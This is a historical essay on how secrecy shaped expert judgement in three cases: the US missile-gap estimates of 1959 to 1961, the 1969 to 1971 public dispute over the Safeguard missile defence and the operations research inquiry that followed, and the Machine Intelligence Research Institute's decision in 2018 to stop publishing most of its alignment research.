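Predicting what the Soviet Union would build was harder, because its government guarded the details of these weapons more closely than almost anything else. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts were treating this as fact. But in August the Hyland Panel, a group of missile experts from industry and the armed forces chaired by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, found that there had been only 15 test launches since its last meeting, instead of the 20 to 30 it had expected. It concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace.

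In the next forecast, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960), analysts calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging the bases of Strategic Air Command (SAC). They doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for so many when the United States could still retaliate, so they forecast 140 to 200. The Army and Navy chose 140. The Air Force chose 185 for mid-1961 but 880 for mid-1964, because its intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority". Even the lowest figure for 1961 was 35 times the actual number.

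According to Parkinson and Potter, the analysts erred mainly because they saw the Soviet Union repeatedly test its first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 was huge and needed a lot of support equipment, and its very cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few launchers and wait for a better missile.

In early 1960 the agencies reviewed the evidence again. The Air Force had its own long list of suspected launch sites but had not shared the supporting data with the committee that coordinated missile intelligence, so for a time even people with clearances could not check the most alarming evidence. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to formally request the data from his own service. When analysts from several agencies went through about 95 suspected sites, they could confirm only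 the known test range at Tyuratam. They classed four others as possible and none as probable.

The agencies disagreed about what this lack of launch sites meant. CIA analysts, drawing on what American contractors had told them about the work a missile force takes, estimated that 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers. They could not explain why they saw no sign of such an effort. The Air Force thought American spying was missing it. In a footnote to *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (August 1960), the Army's intelligence chief argued that a failed search was also evidence, and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". For mid-1963, the director of central intelligence, Allen Dulles, expected about 400 launchers, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200, but the actual number was 91.

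### How insiders found the error

By then the Americans had lost their best source, flights over Soviet territory by the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. The United States stopped these flights after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Parkinson and Potter believe that Powers's flight would have identified launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya and cast doubt on the forecasts if it had gone as planned.

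New evidence came in August 1960, when an American satellite in the secret CORONA programme returned its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union. That October a new type of Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam, and as analysts worked out what had happened, they realised that a second generation of ICBMs was coming. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began meeting British and American officers. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax, and that Khrushchev had almost no ICBMs but wanted to appear to have a huge force.

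The forecasts fell slowly. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), finished in June, still gave a main estimate of 50 to 100 launchers for mid-1961. The analysts admitted they could not confirm the location of any launch site outside the test range. They had based the figure largely on "our sense of the tempo of the program" and on a guess about how much they had missed. The Air Force estimated at least 120, partly because strict Soviet security could be hiding so much. The Army and Navy correctly thought there were no more than a few.

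The Army and Navy had reached the right answer from much the same evidence as everyone else. But they had forecast 140 sixteen months earlier, and low numbers helped them compete with the Air Force for money. Parkinson and Potter similarly argue that the 36 dissenting footnotes of August 1960 suited the short-term interests of the services.

Satellite photographs taken in June and July 1961 settled the matter by revealing two ICBM complexes and ruling out many suspected sites. On 21 September the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The analysts had good coverage of only a little more than half of the likely deployment areas, but their forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 proved right.

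The table shows how the estimates for mid-1961 changed. The August 1960 figures appear in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which its staff prepared that May.

| Date of estimate | Main or CIA figure | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
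| September 1961 | 10–25 | no dissent | about 50 |
| Later count | 4 | | |

The new evidence behind the September estimate also supported a judgement the analysts had reached in secret. In June they had estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, and they kept that figure.

No newspaper or university had a satellite or a spy in Moscow, so outsiders could not have made this correction in 1961. They might have made the Army's argument earlier if they had known that the government had searched for launch sites and found none, because the rest of the argument needed only common sense about negative evidence.

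### What the public could see

A committee under H. Rowan Gaither sent President Eisenhower a secret report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957). It warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs, and that Strategic Air Command would be "almost completely vulnerable under present programs". The public argument began when the *Washington Post* published an account of the leaked report on 20 December 1957. Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, then said that claims in the press were "completely contrary to the report", according to The Press (1957), a New Zealand newspaper. Because the report was secret, readers could not check either account.

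Eisenhower also refused to give the Gaither report to a Senate subcommittee, which an editorial in The Harvard Crimson, *Vacuum*, called "an act of political cowardice". But on 24 December Dulles (1957) reported in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence* that he had compared the report with his own testimony to the subcommittee. He found that, with some exceptions, the senators had already heard its significant claims about Soviet capabilities. When the National Security Council discussed the report, one official agreed that publishing its timetable would be dangerous because of the effect on allies and other nations. The government kept the report secret until 1973, when a review committee led by Eisenhower's son overruled the council, according to The New York Times (1973).

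Publishing the Gaither report in 1957 might have made things worse, because its alarming timetable was wrong and would have carried the authority of an official committee. Critics would also have needed the evidence about Soviet missiles to see how thin it was.

Senators also had trouble telling secrecy from ignorance, even in a closed hearing. In 1959 the secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because analysts now looked at what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. The change was reasonable, but it sounded like an excuse. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a secret Senate hearing on 29 January, demanded to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". When Dulles was vague about failed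 Soviet launches, Senator Stuart Symington asked whether he did not know or did not want to say. Dulles replied that his sources were highly sensitive, and then admitted that he had little information about failures before launch.

### Why the evidence stayed secret

Dulles had good reason to protect his sources. The evidence supporting Eisenhower came largely from U-2 photographs and from monitoring Soviet missile tests. If Dulles had published the photographs, he would have had to admit to spy flights over another country. He would also have shown Soviet officials which areas the cameras had covered, and they could have built their launchers elsewhere. Disclosing Penkovsky's information was even more dangerous, since it could have identified him as the source. The Soviet authorities caught him in late 1962.

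RAND's strict test for secrecy, based on what the adversary would learn, gives a mixed result here. After the Soviet Union shot down Powers, it plainly knew about the flights, so keeping their existence secret protected little. It did not know what the cameras had photographed or how little of the country they had covered.

In 1960 Eisenhower did not have proof that the missile gap was false. His evidence was the slow pace of Soviet missile tests and a search that had found no launch sites outside the test range, and the Air Force could answer that the U-2s had missed large parts of the Soviet Union. The decisive photographs came about six months after he left office. He could still have published the range of the forecasts and the fact that the search had found no such sites. That would have exposed little about his sources, although it would have shown Khrushchev that some American officials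 doubted his boasts. It would also have made it harder for generals such as Thomas Power, the head of SAC, to claim in public that the Soviet Union could destroy America's retaliatory forces.

The correction reached the public through another leak in September 1961. Four days after the new estimate, Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had promoted the missile gap, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the estimated maximum number of Soviet missiles had fallen from about 200 to well under 50. His readers had a much better number but still could not check it themselves.

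The delay had political consequences. John Kennedy, one of the senators who had supported the Air Force's view, campaigned for president in 1960 on the missile gap and won. Parkinson and Potter also blame the controversy for the loss of the U-2, because the controversy had increased the pressure to find launch sites. It is harder to say how many extra weapons the United States built because of the error. The Air Force would have wanted more missiles anyway, and by 1961 the Soviet Union was preparing to deploy a better ICBM.

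### What leaders were told

Secrecy also affected how people inside the government reasoned. In *Presidential Advisors* (1971), the journalist Elinor Langer interviewed George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser and had sat on the Hyland panel in September 1961, and Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's adviser. They were discussing the Vietnam War, which they had studied for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in 1966. Kistiakowsky said that the president received a few pages and McNamara perhaps fifty. By then, he said, officials had selected so much, and protected their agencies' positions so carefully, that the papers bore little resemblance to the underlying data. Wiesner added that the papers "didn't show the true uncertainty".

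Wiesner said he had found the same problem in figures for Soviet missiles, tanks and divisions when he joined the White House. Officials presented the figures as hard intelligence, but the raw material he looked at often did not support them. He and his colleagues made the intelligence agencies discard data they could not justify, and the agencies changed their estimates extensively.

The surviving papers partly support his account. In May 1961 CIA staff prepared briefing notes that gave the agency's view as 50 to 100 launchers, but added that a rigid reading of the evidence could lead to a figure below 50. A shorter summary could easily have left out that line, or the 1958 footnote about arbitrary numbers. The analysts did write down their doubts, often in detail, so part of the problem was how little of their work a busy leader read. Summaries of public documents can lose such doubts too,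 but classification makes the problem worse because fewer people can read the full version and point out what is missing.

Wiesner went further and argued that there would have been no "bomber gap", an earlier false alarm about Soviet aircraft, if intelligence officers had been forced to defend their evidence to sceptics. Kistiakowsky said the same of the missile gap. This is plausible, but Dulles did face hard questioning in January 1960, and the senators mostly suspected him of understating the threat. After another six months of work, the CIA's figure for 1961 was still 150. Questioning helps most when some questioners have no stake in a high estimate. Wiesner and Kistiakowsky were also speaking ten years after the events, and both had by then broken with the government over defence policy.

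Few of the people who knew better spoke out. Kistiakowsky recalled that in the late 1950s and early 1960s hardly any scientists with access to classified information through government work commented publicly on such matters. Wiesner described American electronic spying across Soviet borders in the 1960s, which was so secret that he had to fight to learn about it even as science adviser. Since the Russians already knew about it, he and a colleague concluded that the government was keeping it from the American public.

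### People with clearances, and people without

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND and the Pentagon who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, thought that clearances changed the people who held them. In late 1968 he warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter the government, about this. The only account of the warning is Ellsberg's own, from his memoir *Secrets*, which Mother Jones quotes in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge*.

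Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above top secret. At first the new information would thrill him. Then he would feel foolish for having written about these subjects without it. After about two weeks he would forget ever lacking it and think everyone else was a fool. Only after two or three years would he learn that secret information is often wrong. Meanwhile, whenever an expert without clearances gave him advice, he would wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said people found this so tiring that they stopped listening. They also had to lie to such experts about what they knew, and ended up trying to manage them instead of learning from them.

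Ellsberg's account comes from a memoir he wrote long afterwards, when he had become famous for opposing secrecy, and he may have improved the speech. He did say he had seen the effect in himself as well as in his superiors and colleagues. The question he describes is also sensible. In October 1961, an official who heard an outsider warn of hundreds of Soviet ICBMs would have been right to think the photographs would change the outsider's mind. But the official could easily carry the habit over to questions the photographs did not answer, such as what Khrushchev wanted the missiles for. A historian of Russia with no clearance might have known more than the official about those.

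One remedy is to give clearances to people outside the government. The Hyland panel, for example, had members from companies, universities and the armed forces. It was the first group to notice the slow pace of Soviet testing, although in 1959 it thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. By September 1961 it had concluded that no more than 25 launch pads were operational.

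In July 1971, soon after the Pentagon Papers appeared, Francis Bator, a Harvard economist who had worked in Lyndon Johnson's White House, heard that the government might cut back outsiders' clearances. He wrote to Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asking him to keep "the right set of outsiders" available at short notice, and named Thomas Schelling and himself, among others. He supposed that most of them had not looked at a classified document for months, but wrote that if their clearances lapsed, new investigations would cost about $10,000 each and many people would refuse to go through one. He also warned that a shorter list would tempt officials to use clearances for political purposes, since it is easier to deny a clearance than to cancel one. He thought younger people would suffer most, because they could not write to someone like Kissinger and might never learn that an official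 had marked their files.

A weakness of Bator's list is that the people on it were mostly former officials and trusted advisers, who were likely to share many of the government's assumptions. They might have caught a bad missile count, but they were less likely to question the reasons for counting missiles. Kissinger replied in *Letter to Francis M. Bator from Henry A. Kissinger* (1971) that security procedures were under review and that Bator's views were "both timely and welcome". A member of his staff had drafted the letter and described it in her covering note as "non-substantive".

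## The public dispute over missile defence, 1969 to 1971

Few scientists with access to secrets spoke publicly about Soviet missiles around 1960, but several spoke publicly about American missile defence a few years later. In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, who had long advised the government on weapons, published "Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems" in *Scientific American*. They explained to general readers how an attacker could get warheads past a defence, for example by hiding them among decoys, and they thought that even China could do it.

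Critics were attacking Sentinel, a planned system of radars and interceptor missiles. Government experts had already rejected a larger version in private. *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972) describes a White House meeting in January 1967 between President Johnson, his military chiefs, and every past and present presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director. Johnson asked whether a defence of the whole country against a Soviet attack would work and whether to build it. The experts all said no, though a minority favoured a thin defence against China. That September the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, announced the thin defence, and the government never published its reasons.

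Some of the information the critics needed was not secret. *Stopping Sentinel* (2019) describes how Mack, a critic at the University of Washington, learned the exact sites the army was considering in several metropolitan areas by writing to local newspapers and city officials. By early summer 1968 he could tell a congressman that the sites in at least seven of the first ten locations were very close to population centres. Residents protested when the army began to acquire land near Boston and Chicago.

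The secretary of the army, Stanley Resor, complained in a letter to the secretary of defense that it was hard to answer Bethe, Kistiakowsky and Wiesner without disclosing secrets. He wanted scientists outside the government to publish the answers, and he promised them "all possible assistance". The *Washington Post* printed parts of the letter in February 1969. *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied against missile defence, reprinted them.

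Richard Nixon halted the work for a review when he became president. On 14 March 1969 he announced that even the heaviest defence he had considered could not prevent a catastrophic number of deaths in American cities, which was close to what the experts had told Johnson. He proposed using much the same equipment, under the name Safeguard, mainly to protect the 1,000 long-range Minuteman missiles that the United States kept in underground silos. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) came out against the plan six days later, and the argument moved to the Senate.

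### Five per cent or twenty-five

The administration first had to show that the Minutemen were in danger. Most Soviet missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos, so the administration based its case on a larger missile, the SS-9. According to the Federation of American Scientists, officials suggested that the Soviet Union might have 420 SS-9s by the mid-1970s, each carrying three five-megaton warheads that could fly to separate targets. That would be 1,260 warheads for 1,000 silos. Such forecasts had been top secret in 1960, but officials now made them public because they needed the Senate's votes.

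Albert Wohlstetter, who had studied the survival of bombers for RAND in the 1950s, was the most active supporter of Safeguard outside the government. He calculated that about 5% of the Minuteman missiles, or roughly 50, would survive an attack by the SS-9s. George Rathjens, who had headed a division that evaluated weapons for the Pentagon, put the figure at 25% or more, which meant roughly 250 missiles or more.

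Doty remarks that high-school mathematics is enough for this calculation. The first step is to find the chance that one arriving warhead destroys a silo. It depends on the power of the explosion, the amount of blast the silo can withstand (its hardness) and the warhead's accuracy. The standard formula is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and C is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. Wohlstetter assumed a 95% chance of destroying the silo, which means that R is about 2.1 times C. If C were 50% larger, the chance would fall to 74%. If the yield were one megaton instead of five, with the same accuracy, it would fall to 64%.

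The second step is to allow for missiles that fail. Failures matter much less if the attacker can detect them and quickly aim spare missiles at the same silos, which participants in the debate called reprogramming. Wohlstetter assumed that the Soviet Union could replace 85% of its failed missiles this way. Rathjens told the Senate that he knew of no basis for believing the Soviet Union used reprogramming, and he doubted that the United States did.

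The table shows how much these choices matter for 1,260 warheads and 1,000 silos. The 20% failure rate is invented, so the results in the table are not the two men's.

| Chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo | Missiles that fail | Failures the attacker replaces | Minutemen that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | – | 4% |
| 95% | 20% | 85% | 8% |
| 95% | 20% | none | 19% |
| 74% | 20% | none | 35% |

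Rathjens wrote to the *New York Times* in June 1969 that reprogramming was the major difference between his analysis and Wohlstetter's. Two of Wohlstetter's defenders, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, later called this untrue in a letter printed in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection in the journal *Operations Research*. They wrote that Wohlstetter had also done the calculation without reprogramming, using one-megaton warheads, as Rathjens had, and assuming that each SS-9 carried as many as intelligence analysts thought it could. The result was about the same. If they were right, the rest of the gap must have come from the number of warheads per missile, their accuracy or reliability, or the hardness of the silos.

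Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who opposed Safeguard, had given the Senate a similar list in 1969. He testified that the rival calculations differed only in their assumptions about accuracy, hardness and how the Soviet Union would aim its missiles. Anyone following the hearings could therefore learn roughly why the results differed. It was much harder to learn which assumptions were right, because they concerned Soviet missiles six years in the future. Rathjens said that the estimates rested on each person's technical judgement and reading of the intelligence.

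The dispute over reprogramming missiles to attack new targets shows what a well-informed critic could add. Wohlstetter told the Senate that there were "very familiar, well-known methods" of reprogramming. Garwin noted that the Pentagon had considered such a system for Minuteman and rejected it, as its research director, John Foster, had said. Garwin explained that an SS-9 might need hours of readjustment before it could attack new targets, and that the Soviet Union might have to compute hundreds of flight paths in a few seconds. He wrote that if he were planning the attack, he would build enough missiles to send two warheads to every silo. That would take 2,000 warheads instead of 1,260.

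Rathjens made mistakes too. Howard Margolis, an analyst who wrote a long report on the debate, thought that Rathjens had at first overstated how well the Minutemen would do under pessimistic assumptions, but noted that he publicly retreated from this two months before the Senate voted. Rathjens later admitted that he had also been wrong to criticise Wohlstetter for assuming that the Soviet Union could replace all its failed missiles. Wohlstetter had apparently assumed that 15% of them would not be replaced.

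### Would Safeguard have helped?

Most opponents cared less about these percentages than about whether Safeguard could protect the missiles. Rathjens told the Senate that the Minutemen would become vulnerable sometime in the 1970s and that Safeguard would then make very little difference. The system depended on a few large, expensive radars, and a Soviet attack that destroyed them would leave the interceptors useless.

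Doty added that Safeguard could help only against a narrow range of Soviet forces. If the Soviet Union had many fewer than 500 SS-9s, enough Minutemen would survive without Safeguard, and if it had many more, it would overwhelm the system. A Soviet government that wanted to defeat Safeguard could build more missiles and wait. Hoeber and McGarvey replied that it was unfair to let the Soviet force grow while holding the American defence fixed, since the United States could expand it. Their objection to the method is fair, but the Senate was voting on the system Nixon had proposed, and an expanded one would have cost more.

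The Pentagon soon accepted part of the critics' case. In 1970 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, conceded that the threat might become "considerably larger than the Safeguard defense is designed to handle". He also said that if the defence had to grow, adding smaller radars in the missile fields would cost less than adding more of the existing kind. The critics had recommended smaller radars in 1969. The Senate had already let Safeguard go ahead in August 1969, by 51 votes to 50. The army finished a single site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 1975, and the government abandoned it soon afterwards.

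The two sides also failed to settle whether the Soviet Union could destroy the bombers and the Minutemen together. Opponents said it could not, because an attack on either would give warning to the other. Supporters answered that Soviet submarines could carry out a "pin-down" attack, exploding warheads above the silos to stop the Minutemen from launching until larger missiles arrived to destroy them. Panofsky thought this would require an enormous increase in the number and accuracy of Soviet missiles. Hoeber and McGarvey said that their own calculations showed the danger to be serious, but did not include the calculations in the letter. Doty, who sided with Panofsky, wrote that only classified data could settle the matter in detail, and that one could be confident the Pentagon had not allowed such a weakness to develop. Readers without a clearance could not check these claims and had to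 choose which expert to trust.

### The operations research inquiry

On 8 November 1969, about three months after the vote, Wohlstetter wrote to the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), of which he was a member, and asked it to look into the professional conduct of his opponents. Operations research is the American name for the discipline that Blackett had helped to found. Wohlstetter suggested that the society concentrate on the vulnerability of Minuteman and leave aside other questions in the debate. Its council agreed three days later.

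The council appointed six people, including Engel, who names them all in *Ethics in the practice of operations research* (2001). Rathjens, Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg declined to take part because their chief opponent belonged to the society and they did not. They also told the society that the two sides sometimes disagreed even about the facts, since some of the relevant information was classified and much of the rest was incomplete.

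The committee worked for about eighteen months. In May 1971 the council voted eight to five to release the report, and two of the eight had helped to draft it. The report filled the September issue of *Operations Research*. It began with general guidelines for analysts, which several critics thought sensible. A long appendix judged the 1969 testimony.

In that appendix the committee found that Wohlstetter had done his calculation properly. It identified the assumptions behind both results, and criticised Rathjens for small errors and for bias in some of his assumptions. Rathjens had said he used a Pentagon chart and some data released in 1967. The committee objected that an analyst could reach his estimate from either source alone, but not from the two combined.

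It made other criticisms that are harder to dismiss. Hoeber and McGarvey picked out two of them:

- Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg had written a critique of the Pentagon's case that charged the cost of the whole twelve-site Safeguard system to the defence of Minuteman, although the system also had other purposes.
- Wiesner had claimed, without justification, that he had used the official Pentagon figure for the chance of destroying a silo and that Foster had not.

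The committee agreed with Rathjens that there was no evidence either country had a reprogramming technique. But it accepted Wohlstetter's assumption because he had not claimed that they had one already, and it spent nine pages suggesting how the technique might work. It was stricter with Panofsky, writing that anyone who doubted that a pin-down attack was possible had to consider all reasonable tactics and show that none would succeed. Garwin thought this was backwards, since the supporters had not described a single tactic that would work.

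Near the end of its report, the committee criticised the administration in about two pages. It wrote that officials had mostly avoided the basic question of how easily an enemy could counter the defence. It also wrote that the public debate had not dealt with how much defence the country needed, which it called "a basic failure".

### Objections and replies

Rathjens called the report "technically incompetent". In his letter, which the Federation of American Scientists printed, he accused the committee of using evidence selectively and accepting the administration's assumptions uncritically. He argued that the difference between 25% and 5% came from judgement, and that the mathematics was trivial. He objected mainly that the committee had spent nearly all its effort on whether the Minutemen needed protection, when the Senate had been deciding whether to buy Safeguard. Garwin and Doty made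 the same complaint, as did Douglas Brooks, a member of the society who liked its guidelines but thought that the small differences over Minuteman had no real significance.

The critics also complained about procedure. The committee had no rules set in advance, and Panofsky heard of the investigation only when he received the report. One committee member, Howard Berger, had been a Pentagon official during the debate. According to the federation, which was a party to the dispute, Rathjens had earlier removed Berger from a position at a research institute, and Berger had resigned soon afterwards.

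The society's vice president, Leslie Edie, defended its right to criticise outsiders. He wrote that astronomers had criticised Immanuel Velikovsky's theories about the solar system, although Velikovsky did not claim to be an astronomer. Edie also thought the committee could not have covered every aspect of American defence. Rathjens was less of an outsider than some of his supporters implied, since he had listed operations analysis among his specialties in a directory of scientists.

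Edie had a good argument for publishing criticism, but it does not justify the way the committee did it. The committee could have asked several members on each side to submit questions, or examined the Pentagon's testimony as closely as the critics'. Because it took its subject mostly from one party's letter, even its accurate findings were easy to dismiss. Doty observed that, among people he knew with close knowledge of the subject, every opponent of missile defence criticised the report and every supporter but one favoured it. The White House was delighted. Donald Rumsfeld, then one of Nixon's advisers, congratulated the society's president and suggested "follow-up work" to get the story into the weekly magazines.

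### What the open argument corrected

The Senate hearings exposed errors better than the inquiry did, and much faster than errors came to light in the secret estimates of the missile gap. Rathjens had explained his method to Wohlstetter the day before they testified, and Margolis judged that this explanation was enough to reproduce the estimate. Rathjens and Wohlstetter each had an incentive to look for faults in the other's work, and both had to answer in public.

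Experts with clearances could also contradict the government on matters of fact. Foster had told a Senate committee that he discussed Safeguard with the President's Science Advisory Committee before Nixon's decision. Garwin, a member of the advisory committee, wrote in a letter published in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* that Foster first brought it the plan on 17 March, three days after Nixon had announced it. Nobody outside could have known this. On technical questions Garwin was more limited. Much like the outside reviewers who now read AI companies' unredacted risk reports, he could publish his judgement but not necessarily all the evidence for it.

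Several obstacles to settling the dispute had nothing to do with secrecy. Supporters talked about the danger to Minuteman and opponents talked about Safeguard's weaknesses, so they often failed to answer each other. Doty thought no neutral experts remained by 1969. The administration also valued Safeguard as something to trade away in arms talks with the Soviet Union, and estimates of how many missiles would survive an attack could not show whether that would work.

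Classification hindered outside checking mainly by making assumptions hard to test. Wiesner told Time, in *The ABM*, that analysts lacked vital data about the attacking missiles and the defence, so "we just pick some numbers that seem rational". Philip Morse, the society's first president, feared that its report implied that people with access to secret information must be right about their assumptions. Critics who suspected that an official figure was wrong could say so, but could not always produce a better one.

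The government had good reasons to protect some of these figures. If Soviet planners had known exactly how much blast a Minuteman silo could withstand, they could have worked out how many warheads to aim at it and how accurate those warheads had to be. But the Pentagon could have published the number of surviving missiles for a wide range of assumptions without saying which it believed. The guidelines in the 1971 report similarly advise analysts to check how sensitive their results are to changes in their assumptions. Senators could then have seen that 5% and 25% were both possible, and which disagreements mattered most. They would still have had to decide whether Safeguard was worth buying in either case.

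## Unpublished research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018 to 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, stopped publishing most of its research in 2018, though no law required it to. Outsiders could then follow much less of its reasoning than the public could of the 1969 argument over missile defence. MIRI's staff worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its builders intend. They thought that a system smarter than people was likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrived before anyone had solved that problem.

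On 22 November 2018 MIRI (2018) announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually for an expected safety benefit. Nate Soares, the executive director, signed the announcement, though other staff wrote parts of it. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first prominent group to break with the openness of computer science, where researchers routinely post papers online before peer review. Jack Clark, policy director of the AI company OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about what happens when a research group does this.

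### The project

MIRI described its aim as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares's example was infinity. At ten he could not make sense of how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians worked out better concepts, and by twenty he had learned them. He thought researchers, himself included, were still confused in this way about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

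Until 2017 MIRI had mostly worked on theory, such as how to describe a reasoner that is itself part of the world it reasons about. It then added a more practical project. Most leading AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a very large set of numbers in many small steps to reduce the system's errors. Soares and his colleagues expected such systems to remain too opaque to align. They wanted to build AI on a different foundation that people could understand from the start, and they wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. They did not expect their approach to be faster or more convenient than ordinary methods, and they admitted that many ways of attempting to build such a foundation were shallow or doomed. Outsiders learned little else about the technical content.

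### Why MIRI stopped publishing

One reason for withholding research was the danger of publishing it. Soares imagined that a successful theory of alignment might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps an upper and a lower bound for each number so that engineers know how large the error can be. This does not make computers faster, and MIRI could safely publish a theory of that kind as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it helped researchers invent the methods that can. Publishing a theory like that might speed up the development of the dangerous systems MIRI was worried about, a risk Bostrom would call an idea hazard. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which kind a given insight would be, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

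Another reason was that worrying about danger made it harder to think. Researchers told Soares that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long approval process. Under the new policy they could tell a colleague about an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

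The evidence for this benefit of secrecy is thin, because it consists of researchers' self-reports. MIRI (2020) remarked that small research retreats tend to be unusually productive and that much of their energy presumably comes from their novelty and short length, though it suspected that this was not the whole explanation. Some of the benefit that researchers at closed retreats attributed to secrecy may have come from being somewhere new for a few days.

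Soares also thought that early ideas would help few readers. He compared MIRI's work at that stage to the physicist Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. Most scientists lost little by waiting for the equations, and few people in AI were using even the theories MIRI had finished. The comparison also supports sharing early work, because in Soares's own telling Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's rough version.

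The last reason was that explaining half-formed ideas takes a lot of time. Soares also thought that people who expect an audience drift towards ideas that are easy to defend, and he noted that many startup founders find it easier to concentrate when they work in secret.

Only the first two reasons concern danger. The other two are reasons for not writing papers, and a group can act on those while still showing its rough notes to anyone who asks. Soares wrote that he was trying to convey how he thought about the decision, not to give an argument that would persuade any rational person in his position.

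### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI listed five costs of the policy:

- It would have more trouble attracting new researchers and judging how good they were.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its insights.
- It would get less useful feedback from visitors, remote scholars and other scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and cause social friction.

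MIRI planned to make up for some of the lost recruitment, and it was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. It expected to suffer most of the other drawbacks in full, but still forecast "a significant net speed-up to our research progress".

Bensinger (2018), in *On MIRI's new research directions*, linked to the announcement on LessWrong, where readers discussed the trade-off. Ben Pace thought the policy very bad for building a research field but sensible for a group that wanted only to make progress. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on the value of his three years working alone. Grothendieck was describing how he learned to find ideas, though, and someone who finds ideas alone can still have others check them. David Manheim said that people in biosecurity have a similar problem, because talking publicly about how to prevent an attack can give an attacker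 ideas. He wrote that holding back has a real downside.

Another reader, who posted as TurnTrout, was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited influence on the world and worried that he would spend it rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make the important breakthroughs were probably not yet researchers, and that they would learn the subject from whatever MIRI published. He suggested that MIRI post even rough scraps once it was confident they were safe.

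The same discussion produced two technical criticisms, which give some idea of the feedback MIRI was giving up. John Maxwell argued that MIRI used the word "optimization" for two different things. Mathematicians use it for finding the highest or lowest value of a function, but MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. He thought the two had little in common and that mixing them up caused unnecessary confusion. Charlie Steiner doubted the central idea of the new project. He wrote that a system that can recognise cats has to be very complicated, and he was sceptical that a different foundation could prevent that. He suggested that designers might hide the complexity by building the system from reusable pieces, each small enough for a person to understand.

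MIRI may have had good answers to both, but these readers had only a few sentences of description and could not follow up the doubts they raised.

Maxwell made another suggestion that would have worked even with secrecy. He had read that NASA sometimes gives three teams the same software specification because they are unlikely all to make the same mistake, and he thought several independent AI safety teams would be useful for the same reason. RAND had done something similar in the 1950s, when a second team checked the calculations about bomber bases. MIRI had said that one advantage of its policy was that it could choose which outside groups to show a finding to, including other closed ones. Its later account of the project's end does not mention any outside review.

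### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the new project but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later it published Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon they expected very powerful AI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved to new experiments.

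Soares was unsure why the research had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the subject might be too hard, or the theory behind it might be flawed. Each explanation would call for a different response from anyone considering similar work.

| Possible cause | What an outsider would need to see | What others should do if it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
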